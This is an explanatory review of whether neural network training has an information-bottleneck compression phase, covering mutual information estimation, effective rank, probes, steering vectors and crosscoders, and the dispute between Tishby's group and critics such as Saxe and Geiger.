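# Compression phases in neural network training and when interpretable concepts form

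## Background: measuring compression and finding concepts inside a network

A neural network computes its output in layers. For each input, a layer produces a vector of numbers called activations, and this vector is the layer's representation of the input. Training changes the network's weights in many small steps, so the same sentence has different representations at step 1,000 and step 100,000. Developers often save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

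Some researchers hold that a network first fits its training data, then goes through a longer compression phase in which its representations lose detail about the input that the task does not need. Other researchers attribute this phase to the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies to its summed input) and to the way people estimate information from a finite sample.

The first question is whether training includes a compression phase. The second is whether compression of any kind shows when concepts form, meaning when a network comes to represent something a person would recognise, such as a plural subject or a request it should refuse. If it does, measuring compression could help people choose which checkpoints to inspect in an interpretability audit, an examination of a model's internals for specified concepts or mechanisms.

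### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a variable X with probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, describes it as roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the value of X.

Suppose a network sees one of four equally likely pictures: a tabby cat, a black cat, a spaniel or a terrier. Identifying the picture X takes two yes-or-no questions, so H(X) = 2 bits. The target Y, cat or dog, has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose also that a layer gives both cats the same representation T but gives each dog its own. Someone who sees only T can identify the picture if it shows a dog, but needs one more question if it shows a cat. Each case occurs half the time, so an average of half a bit of uncertainty about X remains.

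The mutual information I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) is how much knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. Here it is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits, so the layer has lost half a bit of information about the picture. T determines whether the animal is a cat or a dog, so I(T;Y) = 1 bit and the layer has lost no information about the target.

Two properties of mutual information matter throughout the dispute. The first is that processing cannot add information, so a representation T computed from X has at most as much information about Y as X does. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) writes this as I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The second is that mutual information does not change when a representation is rotated, stretched or scrambled in a reversible way, even if the result is much harder to read.

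### The information bottleneck and the information plane

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, were not writing about deep networks. Their problem was what a good summary of a signal should keep. A transcript has far lower entropy than the recording of the speech, and it is a good summary only for someone who cares about the words. Their answer was to name a second variable, Y, that fixes what counts as relevant, and then to look for the representation T that minimises

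I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term penalizes every bit of information kept about the input, and β sets the weight given to each bit about the target. The four pictures show how this tradeoff works.

| What the representation keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pictures apart | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both cats merged, dogs apart | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
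| Only cat or dog | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, keeping a bit about the target adds more to the compression penalty than to the reward for prediction, so the best representation is a single point that keeps no information. At β = 2, the best representation keeps only the class. Tishby and colleagues describe the same extremes in general. At β = 0 everything collapses to one point, and as β grows the representation keeps finer detail.

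The information bottleneck theory of deep learning applies this idea to trained networks, proposing that a good layer ends up holding what the target requires and little else. To test this, researchers plot each layer as a point on the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical one. During training, the point moves up as the layer gains information about the target, which is called fitting, and left as it loses information about the input, which is called compression. A layer that went from the top row of the table to the third would move from (2, 1) to (1, 1), keeping all its information about the target. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 experiment, which made the plot popular, showed a short fitting phase followed by a long compression phase.

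Researchers have to estimate these coordinates from a sample of activations. The most common estimator, binning, sorts activations into fixed intervals and counts how many inputs land in each. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) shows how the estimate depends on bin size, using an example of 512 data points in four equally common classes, spread over a two-dimensional layer. With very fine bins, nearly every point has its own bin, and the estimate of I(X;T) is near log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If each class forms a tight cluster inside its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits. If the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, the estimate is close to zero.

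Shrinking a layer's activations has the same effect as widening the bins, so the layer would move left on the plot even if all inputs remained distinguishable. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs and common activation functions, the true I(X;T) is infinite, so the plotted number cannot approximate it. Geiger concludes that much of the compression in published information planes is compatible with geometric compression, in which representations cluster together or concentrate in fewer directions, whether or not any information is lost.

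### Effective rank

Geometric compression has measures of its own, and studies of language models mostly rely on one of them. Collect the representations of many inputs, subtract their mean, and find how their variance divides among perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares, this time with natural logarithms:

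effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

With two directions and shares (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is ln 2, about 0.693, and the effective rank is exactly 2. With shares (0.9, 0.1), the entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and the effective rank is about 1.38. The representations still occupy two directions, but the effective rank is lower because the second direction has a much smaller share.

*The Effective Rank*, by Roy and Vetterli, introduced the quantity for signal processing as a continuous version of the rank of a matrix, and proved that it lies between 1 and that rank. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), computes it from variance shares, as above, using the last token's representation in each text. Conventions differ between papers, and the choice changes the result. In the second example, shares based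 on the singular values of the activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, would be 0.75 and 0.25 and give an effective rank of 1.75.

Effective rank can fall while mutual information stays the same. In the (0.5, 0.5) case, multiplying the first coordinate by three raises its variance ninefold, so the shares become (0.9, 0.1) and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.38. No information is lost, because dividing by three undoes the change.

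Effective rank and binned estimates can also disagree. Shrinking every activation by the same factor changes a binned estimate but not the effective rank, because the shares stay the same. Points that gather into four tight clusters at the corners of a square have compressed in the sense of clustering, but their effective rank is still 2. "Compression" therefore refers to at least three quantities (information about the input, clustering, and the number of directions in use), and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the others.

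### Probes and selectivity

These measures don't identify concepts. To find one, researchers usually start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a frozen representation h. A linear probe computes Wh + b and picks the label with the highest score. If it does well on inputs outside its training set, the concept is linearly readable from h.

A high score can mislead because the probe is itself a learner. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much the probe contributes to the score. For part-of-speech tagging, they built a control task that randomly assigns each word type one of 45 tags and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's score on the real labels minus its score on the random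 ones.

A linear probe on representations from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the larger one could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to pick out of the first layer. Similarly, a probe's accuracy might rise between training checkpoints because words became easier to tell apart, with no change in how the model represents grammar.

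Selectivity also has a weakness, because it assumes that the representation cannot help the probe predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48% accuracy on such a control task and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests gave the opposite ranking. The paper argues that random labels do not guarantee that all the control accuracy comes from the probe. Selectivity is best read as a correction to accuracy, and a low value does not show that a concept is missing.

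### Steering vectors

A probe leaves the model as it was. Steering changes the representation while the model runs and looks at what happens to the output. The usual recipe, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of interpretability methods, needs two sets of inputs, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Average the representations in each set at a chosen layer, and subtract:

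v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it).

Steering then replaces h with h + αv on a new input, where α sets the strength. A vector built from prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it answers can strongly raise or lower the model's tendency to refuse. A concept is steerable if adding such a vector changes the concept's expression in the output as intended.

Success is evidence that the direction causally influences the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, since the vector may disturb several features at once or work through a process the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues add that a vector found on one model, task or kind of text may fail on another.

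### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Unlike probes and steering vectors, a sparse autoencoder does not require someone to name the concept in advance. It is a small network that rebuilds a representation h as a weighted sum of directions, called features, from a large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where D holds more directions than h has coordinates. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, and the penalty keeps nearly all the weights at zero for any one input. People, or language models acting for them, then read the texts on which a feature is most active and try to say what it stands for. Supervised methods often detect a concept better where labels exist, so the reason to use an autoencoder is that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

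Following a feature through training is harder. A model's internal coordinates shift as it learns, so a probe or autoencoder trained at one checkpoint works less well at the next. Training a separate dictionary at each checkpoint doesn't show which features in one correspond to which in another. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for several sets of activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* to compare layers and models. They consider a feature the same if it is active on the same data, even when its direction drifts.

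In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to follow features over training. They chose 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, and took 20 of them from before step 10,000, where change is fastest. The crosscoder reads a token's activations from all 32 checkpoints and produces one shared set of feature weights, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder. If a feature does not exist yet at some checkpoint, the sparsity penalty pushes its decoder vector there towards zero. The length of a feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint therefore shows how strong the feature is at that point in training.

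*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses pairs and triplets of checkpoints instead. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructed ones mostly raised the model's loss by less than 0.2, but by around 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training, so the method is somewhat less accurate over long gaps. Because the weights are shared, a concept whose boundaries moved during training, covering some words early and others late, would probably show up as several features or a blurred one.

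### Present, readable, steerable

Saying that a network "has" a concept can mean that a representation contains information about the concept, that the concept is linearly readable there, or that it is steerable. These can become true at different points in training, so a study of when a concept forms dates only the property it tested.

The easiest condition to meet is that information about a concept is present in a layer. Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information about the input. An untrained layer that keeps its inputs distinct already contains all the information in them, so anything training adds must be in how that information is represented.

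A toy example shows that a concept can become linearly readable without any change in the information a layer carries. Suppose a layer has two activations, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the concept is whether their signs agree. The two activations determine the answer, so the layer carries the full bit of information about the concept. But no straight line separates agreement from disagreement, so the best linear probe classifies only three of the four combinations correctly. If training adds a third activation equal to the product of the first two, a linear probe can classify all four. I(X;T) is unchanged because the first two activations determine the third, but the effective rank rises from 2 to 3, so the concept forms while the representation expands. The definitions therefore don't require compression for a concept to become readable, though whether real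 networks behave this way has to be tested by experiment.

Being able to read a quantity from a network's activations does not guarantee being able to steer the network with it either. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. A linear probe at an early layer predicted how much of a task remained with an R² of 0.95. The researchers then pushed the activations along the probe's direction, far enough to register a fifth of the task as already done. Probes at later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task.

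The steering test was small, with five demonstrations and five injections each, and the probe it used had already shown a flaw. The probe's output hardly changed when the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction, which suggests that it relied on the images alone. A better direction or a different layer might have worked. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can score almost perfectly even when its direction has no useful effect on what the model does.

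## The case that training has a compression phase

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied the information bottleneck to deep learning and argued that a good network should compress its input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that ordinary training produces this compression, even though the training objective doesn't reward it.

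### The 2015 proposal

In a simple layered network, each layer computes its output only from the layer before it. Since processing cannot add information, for hidden layers T₁, T₂ and so on,

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

Information about the input likewise cannot increase from one layer to the next, so a network's layers form a chain of points on the information plane, running down and to the left from input to output. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that each layer should keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the previous layer. Moving deeper into the network would then be like lowering β in the bottleneck objective, with each layer giving up some predictive information for more compression.

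The raw input has the most information about the label, but discarding some of the input's information can help because training data are finite. If a representation takes K distinct values, an estimate of its label information from n examples can be wrong by an amount proportional to K/√n, because a large K leaves few examples for each value. Tishby and Zaslavsky took the effective number of values to be 2^I(X;T), so each bit that a layer discards halves K. They concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", where generalisation means performing well on inputs outside the training set.

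The proposal included no experiment. The path on their information plane was hypothetical, and they saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the optimum.

Tishby and Zaslavsky also suggested a link between compression and linear readability. As β falls, the optimal representation changes structure at certain critical values, for example by merging two clusters. They conjectured that the same correlations in the data determine both these critical values and the points at which simple units can no longer separate the classes with a flat boundary. The conjecture concerns depth in the network rather than time in training.

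### The 2017 experiment

Mutual information is hard to estimate for real images, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby built a task small enough to enumerate. Each input is a string of 12 binary digits representing points on a sphere, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns and 12 bits of entropy. Rotating the sphere does not change the label, and the patterns fall into 64 groups whose members differ only by a rotation. Knowing a pattern's group is enough to predict its label as well as possible, and identifying one of 64 groups takes at most 6 bits. A layer could therefore discard at least half of the 12 bits without making the label harder to predict.

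The labels are slightly random. Each pattern has a score, and a steep S-shaped function turns the score into the probability that the label is 1. The input contains about 0.99 bits of information about the label, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

The network had up to seven fully connected hidden layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2. Its hidden units used tanh, a saturating activation function whose output flattens towards −1 and 1. The researchers trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using the error on a small random batch of examples at a time, and added no penalty for complexity. They estimated information by sorting each unit's activations for all 4,096 input patterns into 30 equal bins. Because they used every possible input and knew the label probabilities, binning was the only approximation. Their estimate of I(T;Y) includes patterns outside the training set,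 so it reflects generalisation.

They repeated this with 50 networks, each with its own random starting weights and random training set, and averaged the results. With 85% of the patterns in the training set, the layers' information about the label rose quickly over the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). Their information about the input, I(X;T), then fell slowly over thousands of epochs, while their information about the label kept rising. By epoch 9,000 the 50 networks had reached nearly the same positions on the information plane.

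Networks trained on only 5% of the patterns went through the same two phases, but their layers lost much of their information about the labels during compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute this overfitting mainly to the compression, which removed relevant as well as irrelevant detail. Compression can therefore make generalisation worse, even in an example used to support the theory.

They also checked whether the trained layers were close to the best possible trade-off. For each layer, they computed the optimal representation at many values of β and chose the β that gave the closest match. The layers lay close to the theoretical limit, with β falling as depth increased, as the 2015 proposal predicted. *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, the abstract of an invited talk, states this result most boldly, claiming that for a certain class of problems such networks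 are "provably optimal universal learning machines". The 2017 evidence for optimality comes from one small task.

Shwartz-Ziv cites later work by Darlow and Storkey that found a similar sequence in a much larger image classifier. They used a generative image model to estimate information in the classifier and saw a short rise in I(X;T) followed by a longer fall. However, compression was less common than expected across the 20 studies that Geiger reviewed.

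These results bear on whether a compression phase exists, but Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also claimed that gradient noise causes the phase and that the phase helps explain why networks generalise. These claims need separate evidence, because measured information could fall for other reasons, and it could fall without improving performance on new inputs.

### Gradient noise as the cause

A gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the error, and each batch of examples gives a slightly different one. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared the size of the average gradient in each layer with how much the gradient varied between batches.

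Early in training, the average gradient is much larger than the spread across batches. The batches give similar gradients, so the weights move steadily towards lower error, which the paper calls drift. As the training error levels off, the average gradient shrinks, and from around epoch 350 it is smaller than the spread. The weights then wander at random, which the paper calls diffusion. Changes that raise the error produce gradients that reverse them, so the weights wander mostly in directions that hardly affect the error. According to the theory, this random movement obscures features of the input that are irrelevant to the label.

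For the last step, the 2017 paper argues that diffusion spreads the weights as widely as the training error allows, which maximises the entropy of their distribution. It then states that this also maximises H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input, and so minimises I(X;T). But entropy over the sets of weights that training might have produced is different from uncertainty about the input in one trained network, and the paper does not derive one from the other.

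Shwartz-Ziv's thesis includes later work with Painsky and Tishby that attempts the derivation. They write the weights during diffusion as w* + δw, where w* is their value at the end of drift and δw is the random change since then. The next layer receives w*·T, which they treat as signal, plus δw·T, which they treat as noise. In wide layers the two terms behave like independent Gaussian variables, so a standard formula for noisy channels limits the information that gets through to

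½ Σ log₂(1 + Aᵢ/λᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the strength of the signal in direction i and λᵢ is the strength of the noise there. If A is 3, a direction can transmit 1 bit when λ is 1, half a bit when λ is 3, and 0.13 bits when λ is 15. In directions that matter to the error, λ stays roughly constant. In the others it keeps growing, so information about irrelevant features fades. The derivation does not depend on the shape of the activation function, so it predicts compression in networks of every kind.

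The weak point of this argument is that it treats δw·T as noise. At any moment the weights are fixed numbers, so T determines δw·T exactly, and this term also carries information about T. The formula limits how much of the original signal w*·T reaches the next layer, but the total information about T can be higher. Shwartz-Ziv accepts that a network with fixed weights is in principle a deterministic map, but argues in the thesis that limited numerical precision and saturating units still lose information, and that diffusion makes the map effectively random in large networks.

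The experimental support comes from varying the batch size. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained a tanh network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and recorded when compression began and when the ratio of the average gradient to its spread changed fastest. Across batch sizes, the two times increased together, roughly linearly. The mechanism predicts this pattern, but batch size also affects how quickly a network fits its data, which could shift both times. Critics of the theory later ran a more direct test, removing the noise by computing every gradient on the full training set.

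For ResNet-32, a larger image classifier, they tracked the noisy-channel formula instead of estimating mutual information. The formula's value fell during diffusion. This is weaker evidence, because the formula already treats the random weight changes as noise.

The theory also offers an explanation for why depth helps. If each layer only has to compress the previous layer's output a little further, K layers should reach a good solution at least K² times faster than one. On the synthetic task, training time fell by a factor of roughly K^1.8, slightly less than predicted.

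Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argue that if diffusion leaves the final weights largely random, many different networks perform equally well, so interpreting a single neuron is meaningless. This would not rule out finding concepts in directions that span many neurons, which probes and sparse autoencoders are used to find.

### Whether fewer bits improve generalisation

The thesis also has a sharper version of the 2015 argument about finite data. For a representation T and m training examples, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues bound the gap between the average loss on the examples and its expected value. For inputs with many dimensions and under some assumptions about their distribution, with probability 1 − δ,

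gap² ≤ (2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2m.

A representation with I bits of information about the input sorts typical inputs into about 2^I groups, and the network has to learn what to predict for each group. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is about 0.45 for a 12-bit representation and 0.06 for a 6-bit one. Removing one bit nearly halves the bound on the squared gap, as doubling the number of examples would. The review *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) presents this equivalence as one of the theory's main implications.

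The thesis adds the caveat that a network learns its representation from the same examples, so it can form groups that suit those examples and no others. It argues that diffusion prevents this kind of overfitting, so the argument about generalisation depends on the disputed argument about noise. The claim about diffusion is also hard to reconcile with the networks trained on 5% of the patterns, which overfitted during the compression phase.

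Even without this problem, the bound would show only that compression is enough to keep the gap small. It would still allow networks that keep more information to generalise well, so it does not support the word "necessary" in the 2015 paper. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves a link between the bottleneck and generalisation error, and finds in many experiments that the error correlates with the amount of unnecessary information in hidden layers. But it calls controlling the bottleneck "not the only or necessary way" to control that error. Geiger's review finds the evidence against a causal link between compression on the information plane and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

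### What deterministic labels rule out

In the 2015 proposal, deeper layers trade prediction for compression. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that accurate networks cannot make this trade when each input has exactly one correct label. Many classification tasks meet this condition, as does any training set in which no input appears twice.

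The proof uses Fano's inequality, which relates errors to uncertainty. Let P be the probability that the network's prediction is wrong, C the number of classes, and h(P) the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability P. For the last hidden layer Tₖ,

H(Y|Tₖ) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(C − 1).

If the network makes no errors, the right-hand side is zero, so the last hidden layer has all H(Y) bits of information about the label. Earlier layers have at least as much as the last one, and no layer can have more than H(Y). All the layers therefore lie at the same height on the information plane and can differ only in I(X;T). Deeper layers may still compress the input more, but they cannot lose any information about the label by doing so. Kolchinsky and colleagues call this a weak trade-off.

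The exact result does not apply to the 2017 task, whose labels are slightly random, but the task still leaves little room for a trade-off. With two classes the second term is zero, so if a network is right 98% of the time, at most h(0.02) = 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the label remain at its last hidden layer. The amount of label information in its hidden layers therefore cannot differ by more than 0.14 bits. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove a similar limit for nearly deterministic labels.

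Deterministic labels also undermine the idea that each layer has its own β. In the earlier example with four pictures, the best representation keeps only the class when β is above 1 and nothing when β is below 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the input determines the label. The gradual fall in β that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found from layer to layer therefore depends on their noisy labels.

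The proof limits how much the layers' information about the label can differ, but it doesn't limit how I(X;T) changes during training, so it doesn't settle whether there is a compression phase. Kolchinsky and colleagues say that their argument "neither proves nor disproves" the claim that stochastic gradient descent favours compressed representations. In their own MNIST experiment, a small noisy layer in a network trained without any reward for compression kept about 11.5 bits about the input, although identifying the digit takes only 3.3 bits. They measured the network after training, so I(X;T) may have been higher earlier.

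The same paper gives a reason to doubt that compression alone produces recognisable concepts. When the researchers rewarded compression more strongly, the network merged digits into shared clusters. In one run, 1 and 7 each had a cluster and the other eight digits shared a third, while other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. The bottleneck objective does not measure similarity between classes, so for classes of equal size, merging border collies with teapots scores as well as merging them with golden retrievers.

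## The case that the activation function and the estimator produce the phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 networks all used tanh, and their only estimator was binning with fixed intervals. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018, updated 2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues varied both and found that the compression phase depended on them. They concluded that the theory's main claims do not hold in general: training need not include a separate compression phase, compression does not explain generalisation, and gradient noise does not cause compression. Other researchers then built new estimators and reported compression in kinds of network where Saxe and colleagues had found none.

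### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the 2017 result using the original code, then replaced tanh in the hidden layers with ReLU, the function max(0, x). ReLU has no upper limit, so after training they found the largest activation the network had reached and divided the whole range into 100 equal bins. The estimate of I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

A larger network trained on MNIST showed the same contrast. Here they used kernel density estimation, which adds imaginary Gaussian noise to each activation vector and estimates information from how much the resulting clouds overlap. For n inputs with activation vectors hᵢ and noise variance σ², the information is at most

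−(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/n) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²)].

This formula depends on the activations only through the distances between them. With two inputs, the bound is 0.32 bits if their activations are σ apart and 0.98 bits if they are 3σ apart, although the two activations differ from each other in both cases.

In a single training run on MNIST, the tanh layers compressed and the ReLU layers did not, except for the output layer, whose sigmoid units saturate. On the original task, an estimator based on the distance from each activation vector to its near neighbours gave the same contrast between tanh and ReLU, averaged over 50 runs. Softsign, which flattens at both ends but more slowly than tanh, also produced modest compression, while softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, produced none.

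### How saturation lowers the estimate

A tanh network usually starts with small weights, which keep its activations in the nearly straight middle part of the curve. In that range it can compute only a linear function, so its weights have to grow before it can learn anything more complicated. As they grow, more activations approach −1 or 1 and fall into the outermost bins.

A single unit can show the effect. Suppose its input is one of eight equally likely values, ±0.25, ±0.5, ±0.75 and ±1, so H(X) is 3 bits. The unit multiplies the input by a weight w, then applies its activation function. The bins have width 0.5, with edges at −0.5, 0, 0.5 and so on. Because the unit is deterministic, the binned estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the distribution of outputs over bins.

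| Weight | Inputs in each tanh bin | Tanh estimate | Inputs in each ReLU bin | ReLU estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1 bit | 7, 1 | 0.54 bits |
| w = 2 | 3, 1, 1, 3 | 1.81 bits | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |
| w = 10 | 4, 0, 0, 4 | 1 bit | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 (empty bins left out) | 2 bits |

At w = 2, the four positive tanh outputs are 0.46, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.96. One is below 0.5 and three are above, and the negative outputs mirror them, so the entropy is 2 × (1/8) log₂ 8 + 2 × (3/8) log₂(8/3) = 1.81 bits. At w = 10, the smallest positive output is 0.987, and all four fall in the top bin.

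As the weight grows, the tanh estimate rises and then falls, like a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. But tanh maps each input to a different output at every weight, so the unit always keeps all 3 bits. ReLU does lose information, because it maps the four negative inputs to zero. This leaves 2 bits at any positive weight, yet the ReLU estimate climbs from 0.54 to 2 as the weight grows. An information plane would therefore show compression only in the tanh unit, even though that unit loses no information.

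Saxe and colleagues worked out the same case for a Gaussian input and 30 bins. With tanh, the estimate rises and then falls towards 1 bit, because a fully saturated unit is equally likely to land in either of the two end bins. With ReLU, the estimate grows without limit.

Saxe and colleagues also measured the original tanh network using bins of equal width in wx, the input to tanh, and found that most layers no longer compressed. On the output scale, these bins become very narrow where tanh flattens. In the example above, bins of width 0.5 in wx would give 3 bits at both w = 2 and w = 10.

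### Why the true value cannot show a phase

A more accurate estimator would not settle the matter, because the true I(X;T) in these networks is either infinite or almost always constant. With continuous inputs, knowing an activation to one more decimal place typically narrows down the input by another factor of ten, which adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. An exact deterministic network puts no limit on the number of decimal places, so I(X;T) is infinite.

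*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves a general version. The theorem applies when at least part of the input distribution has a continuous density and the activation function meets one of two conditions. The function can be smooth with a slope that is always positive, like tanh or the sigmoid, or it can stretch and shrink distances only by bounded factors, like leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs instead of a slope of zero. I(X;T) is then infinite for almost every choice of weights, so it stays infinite throughout training and cannot fall.

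The theorem does not cover plain ReLU because ReLU maps every negative input to zero. For some weights, a ReLU layer has only a few possible outputs, so its information about the input is finite. A ReLU network can therefore compress in the strict sense, whereas a tanh network with continuous inputs almost never can.

When the set of inputs is finite, like the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 task, I(X;T) is finite too. Since X determines T, I(X;T) equals H(T), and Amjad and Geiger point out that it changes only when two inputs start or stop sharing exactly the same representation. Small changes to the weights almost never cause this.

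Saxe and colleagues checked this by measuring the 2017 network at full machine precision. Most layers stayed at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. Only the smallest, last layers lost information, near the end of training, when tanh outputs came so close to their limits that rounding made them equal. In the one-unit example, this would happen at w = 20, where three of the four positive outputs round to exactly 1 in single precision. So the original network lost some information, but much later and in fewer layers than the published plot shows.

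The changing numbers on the plot therefore come mostly from the bins, or from the noise that other estimators add. Neither is part of the network, and either can make networks that compute the same function look different. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a linear network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the input is a standard Gaussian and the analyst adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden activation, the measured information is ½ log₂(1 + w₁²). Lowering w₁ from 4 to 1 and multiplying w₂ by 4 leaves every output unchanged but reduces the measured information from 2.04 bits to 0.5.

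Such estimates can also violate the rule that processing cannot add information. Geiger describes a network in which a 12-unit hidden layer follows a 2-unit one. Throughout training, the estimated information about the input was higher in the 12-unit layer than in the 2-unit layer, because 12 units offer more combinations of bins.

### Training without gradient noise

In the 2017 account, compression begins once random differences between batches dominate the gradient. Saxe and colleagues removed those differences by computing every gradient on the full training set, and compared the result with stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. Tanh networks compressed to a similar degree under both methods, so the measured phase does not need gradient noise. ReLU networks did not compress under either method.

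They also tracked the ratio of the average gradient to its spread. It dropped during training in every case they examined, including ReLU and linear networks that showed no compression. The change from drift to diffusion therefore seems to be common in training, with or without compression. This weakens the batch-size evidence in Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, where that change and compression shifted together in a tanh network. It also conflicts with the thesis's prediction that diffusion compresses representations whatever the activation function, at least when compression is measured with these estimators.

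### Generalisation without compression

To test the link with generalisation, Saxe and colleagues used deep linear networks, whose units apply no activation function. A "student" network learned to imitate a "teacher" network from examples with some noise in the teacher's answers. Because the inputs were Gaussian and the analysis added a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to the hidden layer, a formula gives the information exactly. Poor estimation therefore cannot explain the result, although the choice of noise still affects it.

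Information about the input never fell in these networks. One generalised well and another, with as many training examples as inputs, overfitted heavily, yet their trajectories along the I(X;T) axis looked alike. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns in the original task compressed strongly while they overfitted. Compression and generalisation can therefore each occur without the other, even in very simple networks.

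The design of the linear experiments may have made compression less likely. Every input direction had the same variance, and the researchers drew the teacher's weights independently, so no direction stood out as more useful than the rest. In real data, the high-variance directions may also be the relevant ones, a case Saxe and colleagues did not investigate.

### What happens to irrelevant inputs

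A network that generalises well on noisy data presumably has to ignore some of its input. Saxe and colleagues tested this by training a student network on the outputs of a teacher that used only 30 of its 100 inputs. The student's total information about the input showed no compression phase. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell while its information about the 30 relevant ones grew, so the student reduced irrelevant information during fitting rather than in a separate phase.

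Networks can lose information about irrelevant inputs during training, as the information bottleneck idea predicts, but total I(X;T) does not reveal this loss because gains in information about relevant inputs can outweigh it. Finding out when a network starts to ignore a particular property of its input requires measuring information about that property. The result still depends on the noise added for the analysis, since a small weight on an input in an exact linear network does not erase that input.

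### Bins and noise that adapt to the activations

Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018) report in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs* that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered that the critics had missed compression because of poor estimates. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) identified a problem with the ReLU measurements in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. The largest activation in a ReLU network can differ a hundredfold between layers and between epochs, so a single set of bins covering the whole range can leave all of a layer's activations in the lowest bin.

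They solved this by setting new boundaries for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin holds the same number of distinct activation values. They also built an adaptive version of kernel density estimation, in which the noise scales with the layer's largest activation. They applied both to small networks on the 2017 task, training 50 networks with different starting weights for each activation function.

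The results varied more than either side had suggested. Tanh networks compressed most. Networks with ELU, Swish and a centred version of softplus, none of which saturates at both ends, also compressed on average. Depending on their starting weights, some ReLU networks compressed and then fitted, some only fitted, and in some the estimate for the hidden layers barely moved. Averaged over 50 networks, ReLU showed no clear fitting or compression phase. The runs that compressed first are also a problem for the original theory, in which fitting comes before compression.

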